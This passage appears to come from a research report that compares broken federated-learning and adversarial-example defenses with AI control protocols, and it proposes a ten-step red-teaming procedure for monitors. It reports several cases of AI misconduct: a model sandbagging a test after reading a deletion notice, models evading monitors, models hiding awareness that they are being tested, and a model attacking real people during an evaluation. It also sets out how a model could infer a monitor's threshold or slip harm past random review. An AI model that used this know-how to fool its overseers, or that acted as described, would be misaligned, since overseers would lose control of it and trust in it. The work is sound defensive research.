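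Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker who knows the whole model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the slope useless to the attacker, for example by rounding pixel values or adding random steps. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual search couldn't find them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the useless slope with an approximation, or averaged it over the random steps. Six of the seven then failed completely, and the other failed partly.

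One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, and measured 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced that to 30%, while adversarial training alone keeps about 50% accuracy. Adding the encoding made the model less robust because the attack used in training was too weak. Another defense resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had ruled out an attack on all the random choices at once as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging over samples of those choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

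They also listed five signs that a defense only blocks the search for an attack. One is that an attacker with less information does better than one with more. In FLTrust's original tests, the old attack on Krum sometimes did far more damage than the attack built for FLTrust, which is a similar sign. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

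By 2020, designers of image defenses had largely accepted that they should attack their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were in 2020. They then broke all thirteen recent defenses they examined. Most of these added no robustness. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

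These attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had run. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without asking what the new defense had changed. Cao and colleagues avoided this mistake with FLTrust, but their attack still focused on a single round, as the older one had. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported bypassing all twelve language-model defenses they examined.

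Only part of the pattern carries over to images. In both fields, designers measured something other than robustness and tested their defenses with attacks that were bound to fail. But an attack on a single image can't build up over training rounds, and it has no earlier round to use as a reference point.

### Filters for training data

Data sanitization is closer to robust aggregation. The operator removes unusual-looking examples from outsiders' data before training on it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters on linear classifiers. Some measured how far an example lies from the center of its class or from its nearest neighbors, and another removed examples that the model fits badly. Each filter discarded 5% of the data.

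The five filters stopped every existing attack tested. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past all five at once, because an attacker may not know which one the operator uses. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The attacks place the poisoned examples close together, so that each looks normal beside its neighbors. Hostile workers lower their Krum scores the same way, by sending copies of the same update. For classifiers with two classes, Koh and colleagues proved that if the set of examples the filter accepts is fixed and convex, copies of just two poisoned examples can achieve whatever a varied set can. Against a simpler attack without clustering, two of the filters held the spam classifier's error to 11%. These filters judge each example separately, much as Krum and trimmed mean judge each round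 separately, and in both cases the harm comes from many small contributions in the same direction.

The attacker's knowledge mattered more here than it did for most aggregation rules. When the attacker was wrong about the operator's training method or loss function, the filter for badly fitted examples prevented much of the damage. The other four filters didn't benefit from the attacker's mistake. The attacker also had advantages that a real one might lack, such as a copy of all the clean training data.

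### Why the record gives no failure rate

Failed attacks seldom appear in print. If researchers try to break 40 defenses, succeed with ten and write papers about only those ten, readers see ten failures in ten defenses, although the true failure rate is one in four. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even papers about successful attacks usually leave out the attempts that didn't work.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works, because the attack may have been poor. Koh and colleagues tested one of their attacks on a model that distinguishes ones from sevens. With 30% poisoned data, the attack raised the error by at most 7.5 points, whereas an earlier, more specialized attack had raised it by 39.

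The table at the start of this section includes only defenses that somebody broke, so we can't use it to estimate how often defenses fail. The review by Khan and colleagues covered 50 papers that proposed defenses for federated learning, many more than are in the table. Some of the defenses outside the table may be sound. Others may have no published break because nobody has tried to break them, or because somebody tried, failed and didn't publish the attempt.

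The two studies of image classifiers are better evidence because they began with a list of defenses. Tramèr and colleagues say they report on every defense they initially selected. If those thirteen were a random sample, breaking all of them would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defenses can be broken. But they chose only one defense for each idea, all from three leading conferences. Athalye and colleagues set aside two defenses with proofs and one whose designers claimed security only against attackers who can't see the model. Both results therefore concern unproven defenses with ambitious claims.

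For aggregation rules, the closest equivalent is the comparison by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who tailored attacks to six well-known robust rules and did serious damage to all of them. These were also the rules that attackers had studied longest.

Selection also distorts reported effect sizes. An attack paper may give the best result from several settings, as happened with Chameleon Poisoning, and errors in published code have made some backdoors look more successful than they were. Defense designers have the opposite incentive, since a defense that fails its own tests rarely becomes a paper. They also have the harder task because, as Athalye and colleagues note, they have to show that no attack can succeed, while a single successful attack refutes a defense.

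### Defenses that held within their limits

Two of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 performed about as well as claimed, and both used adversarial training. The stronger one retained 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. The other retained 15% under changes half that size. Its designers had reported 16% after running a strong attack of their own, which is why the attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered the figure so little. Neither result implied much protection against other kinds of changes to the image.

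In federated learning, three defenses held up against attackers who knew the defense: the limit on update length when few workers were hostile, DnC when workers had similar data, and EnCAgg even with a hostile majority. But in each case, the people recommending the defense had designed the attack.

Certified defenses come closest to avoiding the stand-in problem, because their guarantee concerns the model's accuracy on each test input. The guarantee holds while the number of hostile workers stays below a stated threshold. Shejwalkar and colleagues list two certified defenses in a comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 workers. These defenses reached 74.2% and 64.1% accuracy, while plain averaging reached 86.6%, so an operator would give up at least 12 percentage points of accuracy for the guarantee.

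## How far an AI control protocol resembles an aggregation rule

An aggregation rule and a control protocol both have to get useful work out of participants that may be hostile. We can learn about protocols from broken aggregation rules only where the parts of each correspond, and some parts correspond much better than others.

| Robust aggregation | AI control | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
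| Update | Action, such as a change to code | Loosely, because the server blends updates while an action takes effect whole |
| Aggregation rule and its cutoff | Monitor and its threshold | Closely |
| Differences between honest workers | Variety in a model's ordinary work | Closely |
| Rounds of training | Months of deployment | Closely if harm builds up slowly, hardly at all if one act is enough |
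| Trusted dataset | Trusted monitor | Fairly closely, but an attacker can mislead a monitor |

### Hiding in ordinary work

If the staff read only the 100 most suspicious of a day's 10,000 code changes, the monitor works much like trimmed mean, which discards a fixed number of extreme values whether or not a hostile worker sent them. Even an attacker that looks suspicious can get past either one by looking less suspicious than enough of the honest work, which is how HIDRA got past the block-wise filter.

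This is easier when honest work varies a lot. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the defender's difficulty, which is that a strange input may be an attack or may just be something new and genuine. For distributed learning, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, put a number on the cost. They proved that no method can give a guarantee unless the hostile share of workers stays below

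$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

where $B$ measures how quickly honest workers' disagreement grows with the size of their average gradient. If $B$ is 0, the limit is one half. If $B$ is 1 it falls to a third, and if $B$ is 2 it falls to a sixth. Nobody has a formula like this for coding assistants, but the pressure is similar. The more varied the honest work, the higher the company has to set the monitor's threshold to keep false alarms from swamping the reviewers. Unlike a server that has to accept whatever data its workers hold, a company can reduce the variety by giving the model a narrower job.

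### A small thing to trust

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why even a little trusted data helps so much. If half of a dataset is fake, the fake half can be a shifted copy of the real half, and no analysis of the dataset can tell them apart. The paper's method instead produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of them accurate, and then uses a small verified dataset to pick the right one. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the experiments in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), a fairly small clean dataset was also enough, even when more than half of the data was corrupt.

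A trusted monitor plays a similar role to verified examples, which stay correct whatever the attacker does. But the monitor has to read material that the untrusted model wrote, and it can misinterpret that material.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured another weakness by having one language model grade the answers of others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it made the same ones. It underrated models more accurate than itself. A trusted monitor is usually weaker than the model it monitors, so it might flag good work it can't follow and pass errors it would have made too. The questions were multiple-choice and none of the models was trying to cheat, so the test probably understates the problem.

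### Copies of one model are not a majority

Without trusted information, a server needs an honest majority, as Farhadkhani and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose the right answer is −1 for the data held by half of the users and +1 for the data held by the other half. If either half might be hostile, the server has to end up close to −1 in case the first half is honest and close to +1 in case the second half is, but it can't do both.

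A company that runs 100 copies of a model cannot assume that most of them are honest, because if training made the model hostile, all 100 copies are hostile. They may not need to communicate to act together, since copies that reason alike can arrive at the same plan separately, as XFED's workers did.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, take the analogy literally and propose that several AI systems vote on each decision. To withstand $f$ faulty systems, they require $3f+1$ systems in total and the agreement of $2f+1$. With four systems of which one is faulty, three must agree. Any two groups of three have at least two members in common, so at least one honest system belongs to both, and it won't approve two conflicting decisions. With four copies of one model, however, the number of hostile systems may be either zero or four. deVadoss and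 Artzt warn that identical copies can all fail in the same way, and recommend systems with different designs, training data and suppliers. Voting among copies can still help if the cause lies outside the model, for example if only one copy has read a document with malicious instructions hidden in it.

Different models may be less independent than they look. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimate how many independent forecasters a group of $N$ models is worth if their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

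$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Copies of the same small open model had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to 2.2. By this formula, even an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to no more than 2.5.

Larger models don't seem to be more independent. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

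Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, since a hard question is hard for all of them. All these figures also concern honest mistakes. Two models may overlook the same security hole without both being inclined to exploit it. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to expect less from a second model as a monitor, but weak evidence that it would join an attack. Control protocols still can't assume an honest majority, which favors the attacker and is why they rely on trusted monitors and people instead of votes.

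### One act may be enough

PoisonedFL worked over thousands of rounds, and in each round the server averaged the hostile updates with honest ones. A control protocol doesn't average a model's actions, so if a model deletes a customer database, the 9,999 harmless things it did that day don't reduce the damage. This favors the attacker, because a model that behaves well 99.99% of the time can still be dangerous.

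The advantage shifts to the defender if the harm takes many steps. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each harmful step, independently of the others. A one-step plan succeeds half the time, and a ten-step plan succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Attacks on aggregation also took many steps, but the server usually discarded a bad update and let the worker send another in the next round. By contrast, a company that catches its model sabotaging code can take the model out of service.

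Companies can make one-step harms more likely to require many steps by limiting what each action can do, much as a norm limit restricts each update.

### Models as insiders

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argues for such limits in his essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 10, 2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the essay's term for today's AI systems.) He says companies give models their most sensitive data and let them take critical actions, even though nobody can trace a model's behavior to particular training data or parameters. A supplier's assurances, he argues, don't relieve a company of responsibility for the result. The company should therefore treat a model like any powerful insider, "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or come under someone else's control.

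Nadella wants the company to assume from the start that the model is compromised, which is close to the Byzantine assumption. The company should set the model's permissions outside the model, where it can't alter them, and keep records it can't tamper with. No model should verify its own work, and an authorized person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. Nadella also warns that relying on one opaque model to watch another only produces "nested black boxes".

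The essay sets out principles and reports no tests. Permissions alone can't separate harmful code changes from useful ones, because a coding assistant needs the same permission to make either. A person or another system still has to judge the change itself.

### How a model could know the protocol

An insider is better placed than a hijacked phone to learn about the defenses, and some of its knowledge may come from training. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against language models, notes that the training data of such models covers nearly the whole internet. That data therefore probably includes published designs for control protocols and papers on their weaknesses. A model could learn from these what kind of protocol to expect, but not which threshold a particular company uses.

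The model might find the threshold in the company's own files. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may come across the monitor's instructions, or someone may ask it to maintain the monitor. The company can prevent this if it remembers to block access to every copy, including those in old emails and meeting notes.

A model could also work out the protocol from experience, by noticing which of its actions fail and which changes come back from review. Hostile workers did something similar by comparing successive global models. A model that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can't combine clues across tasks unless it leaves notes for itself. But if the developer trains the model on records that include the monitor's verdicts, training may combine the clues instead.

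A model that learns little about the control protocol may still be dangerous, because attacks on aggregation often worked nearly as well when the attacker didn't know the rule.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. Its users only have to protect the key, a short value that they can easily change.

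CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. Users can have different keys for different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas designs are hard to vary. Users can also calculate how hard a random key is to guess (a 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values), but nobody can calculate how long an enemy will take to guess a design. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, adds that security based on secrecy is fragile because it can't be restored once the secret is out.

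A control protocol can have something like a secret key if it makes some choices at random, as a server running DnC does when it picks parameters. Suppose the staff read a random 1% of all changes and recognize every harmful one they read. Even a model that knows this arrangement in full faces a 1% chance of discovery for each harmful change and cannot lower it. After 69 harmful changes, the chance that the staff have read at least one is 50%. But a model that needs only one harmful change goes undetected 99% of the time, so a protocol can't rely on random checks alone.

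Hiding a design can still be useful despite Kerckhoffs's principle. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's page on *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire argued in 2004 that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well once attackers can easily probe a defense again and again, as hackers can with a firewall or a popular program. An army often has to hide its plans. In CITP's example, the only way to protect a troopship is to conceal its route, since no key would make a known route safe. Swire also thought that secrecy helps surveillance a great deal, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) reports, and a monitor is a form of surveillance.

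CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from a security research center at Purdue University, says that a hidden design forces attackers to probe, which may give them away, but it advises against relying mainly on secrecy. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) observes that hidden mechanisms stop most attackers because most attackers aren't sophisticated. This offers little reassurance if the attacker is a highly capable model.

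*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gives a formal argument for openness. In its game, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Hidden systems take more effort to examine, which deters well-meaning hackers more because they usually gain less from finding a flaw. The hackers who still examine hidden systems are therefore more often malicious. With enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a hidden system than in an open one. The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without effort.

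This is relevant to whether a company should publish its protocol for outside researchers, but has little bearing on whether to show it to the untrusted model, which is already inside and isn't choosing between targets. A company could also show the design to selected outsiders and withhold it from the model, which would give it some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy, provided the protocol still works if the model learns the design.

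### Who gets to practice

Fang and colleagues' attacker could test attacks on its own copy of the aggregation rule, but a deployed model usually has no copy of the monitor. It can reason about what the monitor would flag, but it can only test its guesses by acting, and each attempt leaves a record and may end its deployment. The defender loses some of this advantage if the monitor is a publicly available model and the untrusted model has enough computing power to run a copy, which is a good reason to restrict that power.

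An aggregation server can ignore a phone that sends strange updates, but it can't examine the person behind them. An AI developer, by contrast, can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail, inspect the model's internal activity, retrain it or withdraw it. No operator in the aggregation literature had powers like these, and they are probably the defender's greatest advantage in AI control.

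If a retrained model no longer triggers the monitor, it may have stopped attacking or become better at hiding, and developers can't tell which from the monitor's scores alone. Withdrawing a model is expensive for a company that can't work without it. Following Nadella's advice not to depend on any one model for an important outcome would make withdrawal easier.

### No ruler for language

Krum, the filters and the norm limit all begin with a distance between vectors. Research on image classifiers likewise limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. Rando and colleagues point out that attacks on language models have no comparable limit. In a program, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" adds one character and may open a security hole, while a complete rewrite may leave the program's behavior unchanged.

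Without a distance between actions, a protocol's designers can't prove the kind of bound that survived many attacks on aggregation rules. They could turn actions into vectors and measure the distance between those, but that distance, like a monitor's suspicion score, would be a stand-in for the real goal.

The missing distance also hurts the attacker, by making attacks harder to find. Rando and colleagues explain that automated searches work poorly on text, because it consists of separate symbols that a program can't adjust by small amounts, and that human experts were still finding the strongest attacks. A developer whose own search fails therefore learns less from the failure. On balance, the missing distance favors the attacker, who needs one action that works, while the defender wants assurance about every action.

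### Does the analogy mislead or warn?

There is a good case that the comparison misleads. Most of the broken rules combined numbers from many strangers, and the attacks exploited the geometry of how those numbers were combined. A control protocol judges the actions of one system that its developer can study, and it can include human review. Some of its tasks may also be simpler. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that language models are easier to secure in one respect, because a developer can forbid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier has to be right about each picture. A company could likewise forbid a model from ever copying its parameters to an outside server. They reply that attackers can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, which is a more serious problem for preventing sabotage hidden in code than for blocking a single forbidden file transfer.

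Rando and colleagues point out that the older problems had clear goals, limited attackers and simple measures of success, and that researchers still made slow progress and often overestimated their defenses. They argue that a field that can't solve the well-defined version of a problem has little hope of solving the vague one. This doesn't quite follow for AI control, because the developer can inspect and withdraw the attacker, which defenders couldn't do in the older problems.

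The analogy is therefore a bad way to estimate how often control protocols will fail, but it is more useful for seeing how their designers might fool themselves. Krum's designers tested the rule with an attack it was certain to reject. That mistake didn't depend on vectors or majorities, so a team that tests its monitor only with crude sabotage would repeat it.

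## Testing a control protocol against a model that knows it

Most of the failures in the aggregation literature point to something a better test would have included. The table lists ten steps for testing a control protocol and the case each one is based on.

| Step | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the attacker it covers | Attacks on large phone services, which assumed far more hostile workers than anyone could control |
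| 2. Give the red team the whole protocol | Krum, whose designers tried a reversal that its formula was sure to discard |
| 3. Report results at several levels of knowledge | Min-Max, which did well without knowing the rule |
| 4. Vary the size and timing of attacks | Krum, which fell to small reversals, and FLTrust, which fell to a push repeated for thousands of rounds |
| 5. Measure harm itself | Krum and the median, whose proofs limited distances and gradients while accuracy collapsed |
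| 6. Run the same attacks with no defense | *A Little Is Enough*, which hurt plain averaging less than the robust rules |
| 7. Test the version in use | The block-wise filter, which lacked the proof of the full filter |
| 8. Let the red team move last | Centered clipping, whose designers used only attacks older than the rule |
| 9. Record the red team's effort | FLTrust, whose designers searched too crudely to find its weaknesses |
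| 10. Repeat the test for each new model | The attacks of 2019, which did about half as much damage as those of 2021 |

The most detailed guidance on such tests comes from research on image classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because other researchers were quickly breaking most published defenses. They warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the best defenses fail to. The same warning applies to these ten steps.

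### A claim that a test could refute

Carlini and colleagues want every defense to come with a threat model that covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, either no experiment can refute the claim that the defense works, or a trivial experiment can. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses the same three headings.

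The claim "our coding assistant is safe" can't be tested because it is too general. A company might instead claim that the chance of a security hole in its payment software reaching customers is below 1%, even if the model has read the whole protocol and is trying to plant one. The claim would also specify that the model can edit two code repositories for a month but can't alter the monitor.

Code has no equivalent of the pixel limits used for images, so the claim has to list what the model can access, how long it works, whether it keeps notes between tasks and how many copies run at once. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack beyond the stated limits doesn't break the defense, even if it is instructive. This rule is fair to designers, but it also rewards them for claiming little. If a company tests an assistant without internet access and then connects it to the internet, the test no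 longer covers how the company uses it.

### What the red team knows

The red team should get the protocol's code, the monitor's instructions and threshold, and the results of earlier tests. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, but they accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it by using the system. A fresh random choice of which changes the staff will read meets both conditions. A fixed threshold may not, because a model that sees enough of the monitor's verdicts could estimate it.

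The company should repeat the test with red teams that know less. One might know only its task, another might have read the published research on control protocols, and another might see the monitor's verdicts on its earlier work. Carlini and colleagues consider withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defense the bare minimum, and they are right that it is little evidence of safety. But comparing the red teams' results shows how much the company depends on secrecy. If the uninformed red team does almost as well as the informed one, hiding the design achieves little.

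The comparison also exposes bad tests. If the informed red team does worse than the uninformed one, as happened in some of the FLTrust experiments, it hasn't searched well enough for attacks.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, clearly reports which attackers its results cover. It tests defenses for AI agents that browse the web and may encounter malicious instructions in pop-ups. Some attackers adapt to the defense, some don't, and some reuse web pages they had optimized against another agent. An adaptive attacker gets at most ten rounds of feedback and can't change the user's task, the agent or the defense.

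### Size, timing and harm

For a coding assistant, the test should include attacks ranging from a subtle flaw in one function to the deletion of a database. The attacks should also vary in timing. If a company plans to use a model for months, a one-afternoon test can't rule out harm that builds up slowly.

Researchers should report the harm that got past the protocol, such as how many security holes reached the finished product and what an intruder could do with them, rather than the monitor's average suspicion score.

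How testers average the results also matters. Let $L_x(D,a)$ be the damage that attack $a$ does to defense $D$ on task $x$, with $T$ tasks in total. Then

$$\max_a \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x} L_x(D,a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x} \max_a L_x(D,a)$$

An evaluation can report the score of the best single attack or the score of an attacker who picks the best attack for each task. Carlini and colleagues recommend the second. Suppose one attack succeeds on three of ten tasks and another succeeds on three different tasks. Each attack has a 30% success rate, but an attacker who always chose the right one would succeed on 60% of the tasks. The higher figure is somewhat pessimistic if the model can't tell in advance which attack suits which task.

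### No defense, and a deliberately weak one

When every attack fails, the protocol may be strong or the red team may be weak. Running the same attacks without the protocol helps distinguish the two. If a model sabotages the code in 6% of attempts without a monitor and in 5% with one, the monitor stopped only a sixth of the attacks that would have worked, even though 5% looks good on its own. The baseline could even show that a protocol does harm, for example because staff read less carefully once they trust the monitor.

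Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on defenses that other researchers have already broken, or on a system with a deliberate flaw. Someone outside the red team could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the control protocol. If the red team finds only three of them, its failure to find any in the real protocol is weak evidence that there are none.

The test should also measure how much honest work the protocol obstructs. For defenses that reject suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how often legitimate inputs are rejected at each threshold. Suppose one threshold catches 80% of harmful code changes and flags 1% of honest ones, while a stricter threshold catches 95% and flags 10%. With 10,000 changes a day, the staff would get about 100 false alarms at the looser threshold and 1,000 at the stricter one. If they have time to read only 100, they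 can't use the stricter threshold.

### The version in use

Testers can easily end up testing a better protocol than the one the company runs. They might use a monitor too expensive to run on every change, or reviewers who know a test is under way and have plenty of time for it. Carlini and colleagues ask that attackers get the complete defense, from input to final decision, and that designers release the same model they used in their experiments.

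Companies also change their protocols after launch. If a company relaxes the monitor's threshold because it raises too many false alarms, the old test result no longer applies. The company would need at least a short new test, with attacks chosen to exploit the change.

### The last move and the effort behind it

Designers tend to improve a defense until it withstands the attacks they have, then report that it withstands them. To avoid this, the company should give the red team another turn after the blue team's last change and report the outcome. If the blue team then makes a repair, the red team should get another turn.

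Carlini and colleagues say that published attacks with their default settings are not enough to test a new defense, because researchers tuned them to older ones. Attacks also often fail because testers make fixable mistakes in applying them. A monitor trained on the red team's earlier attacks needs to be tested with new ones, since it may have learned to recognize only the earlier ones. To find new attacks, a red team can follow the approach of Tramèr and colleagues, who read each paper for reasons the defense might fail, looked for more in its source code, and only then built their own attacks.

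Fixed tests have misled designers of language-model defenses too. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that methods with strong results on fixed benchmarks failed once attackers could adapt. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that the monitors in control protocols can also miss many more attacks in a demanding test than in a standard one.

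The red team should record how many hours, attempts and computers it used, and whether it was still improving when it stopped. For automated searches, Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate. If a red team succeeds in 2% of attempts after ten hours of preparation, 5% after twenty and 9% after forty, the 9% mainly reflects how much time it had.

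The testing has to start again when the company replaces the untrusted model, because a more capable model may find attacks that the old one couldn't. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. An unchanged protocol that passed with last year's model may therefore fail with this year's.

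### Illustration: 300 attacks and no success

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a harmful change past a protocol, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability $p$ of success, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

At $p = 1\%$, this is about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%. One success would have raised this limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

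The limit covers only the attacks that the red team tried, in the proportions it tried them. If the 300 attempts were split evenly among ten kinds of attack, one kind could work 10% of the time and still have a 4% chance of failing in all 30 of its attempts. A hostile model that had found this kind would use nothing else. The calculation also leaves out any attack that nobody on the red team thought of. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues warn against running many nearly identical attacks. They also point out that random trials reveal little about rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

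The risk from a 1% success rate depends on what the company does after an alarm. If the model can carry on each time the monitor catches it, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the company withdraws the model after the first alarm, the chance stays at 1%, because the first attempt has to succeed. The claim should therefore state what the company will do after an alarm.

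### Illustration: reading 2% of actions at random

Now suppose the staff read a random 2% of a model's actions and recognize every harmful one they read. If the model commits one harmful act, they miss it 98% of the time. If it commits fifty, the chance that they miss all of them is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$$

On average, the model will have committed 50 harmful acts by the time the staff read one. That may be acceptable if each act wastes a little computing time, but not if each one sends a customer's records to a stranger.

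This result, unlike the red team's, also covers attacks that nobody has imagined, because the model can't influence which actions the staff read. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to tests where proofs are possible, and random selection is one part of a control protocol that allows a one-line proof.

The proof does not establish that the staff recognize harm when they see it. If they recognize only half of the harmful acts they read, the chance of missing all fifty rises from 36% to about 60%. The company can measure their recognition rate by adding known examples of sabotage, made harmless, to the work they review.

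### When the red-team model holds back

The procedure assumes that the model playing the attacker does its best. If it doesn't, the protocol looks safer than it is. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note stating that the developers would delete high-scoring models. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score.

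Models may also refuse openly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage of safety research in four frontier models and found no confirmed instance, but two of the models often refused to take part. Refusals can greatly change a result. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 beat a monitor in 45% of its attempts in one simulated test. That figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all the model's runs. If refusals were equally common in that test, counting them as failures would have lowered the rate to about 16%. The 45% better indicates what a willing model could do, but a red team should report both numbers.

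A model that recognizes the test and says nothing is harder to deal with. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The classifiers could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, which suggests that the model represents the difference internally. Anthropic's own audit of a newer model, Mythos 5.2, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that in earlier models, removing the awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it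 reduced such behavior.

A model knowing that it is in a test is a bigger problem for tests of its intentions than for tests of a control protocol. The red team supplies the intent to attack, so the model can still attack well if it cooperates. The red team can also train the model to attack instead of just asking it to, and can add attacks written by people and by other models. The planted weaknesses help too, because a model that finds few of them is either incapable or not trying, so its failure to beat the protocol is poor evidence that the protocol works. None of these checks would catch a model that exploits the planted weaknesses but saves its best attack for real use, so a safety case should leave a margin for that possibility.

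Testers should count a model's bad conduct even if the model thought everything was simulated. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They still recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment.

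### Useful protocols that fail the test

A test against a fully informed attacker may lead a company to reject a protocol that would have worked well for it. Similarly, in federated learning, laboratory attacks with 20% hostile workers made simple rules look hopeless, although a plain norm limit was enough for large phone services. Carlini and colleagues concede that if attacks are very unlikely and errors do little harm, a defense may not be worth even a small loss of ordinary accuracy.

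But a company doesn't have to discard the protocol because of a poor result. Suppose the protocol stops 99% of attacks by an uninformed model and 60% of attacks by an informed one. The company might let the model write documentation under this protocol but not work on payment software. Tramèr and colleagues discredited the evidence for the thirteen defenses they broke, but they say some of the underlying techniques may still have merit.

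The comparison with phone services is also less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker there would first have to break into many devices, while the company has already given an untrusted model its access.

### The cost and danger of testing

Thorough tests are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers who evaluate frontier models are already struggling with the pace of development and the rising cost of computing. Repeating ten steps for every model would add to their burden.

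Some of the steps take little work. The no-defense baseline can reuse attacks the red team has already built, and recording effort is quick. Handing over working code may save the most time. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them. A company can also reserve the full procedure for models that could do serious damage.

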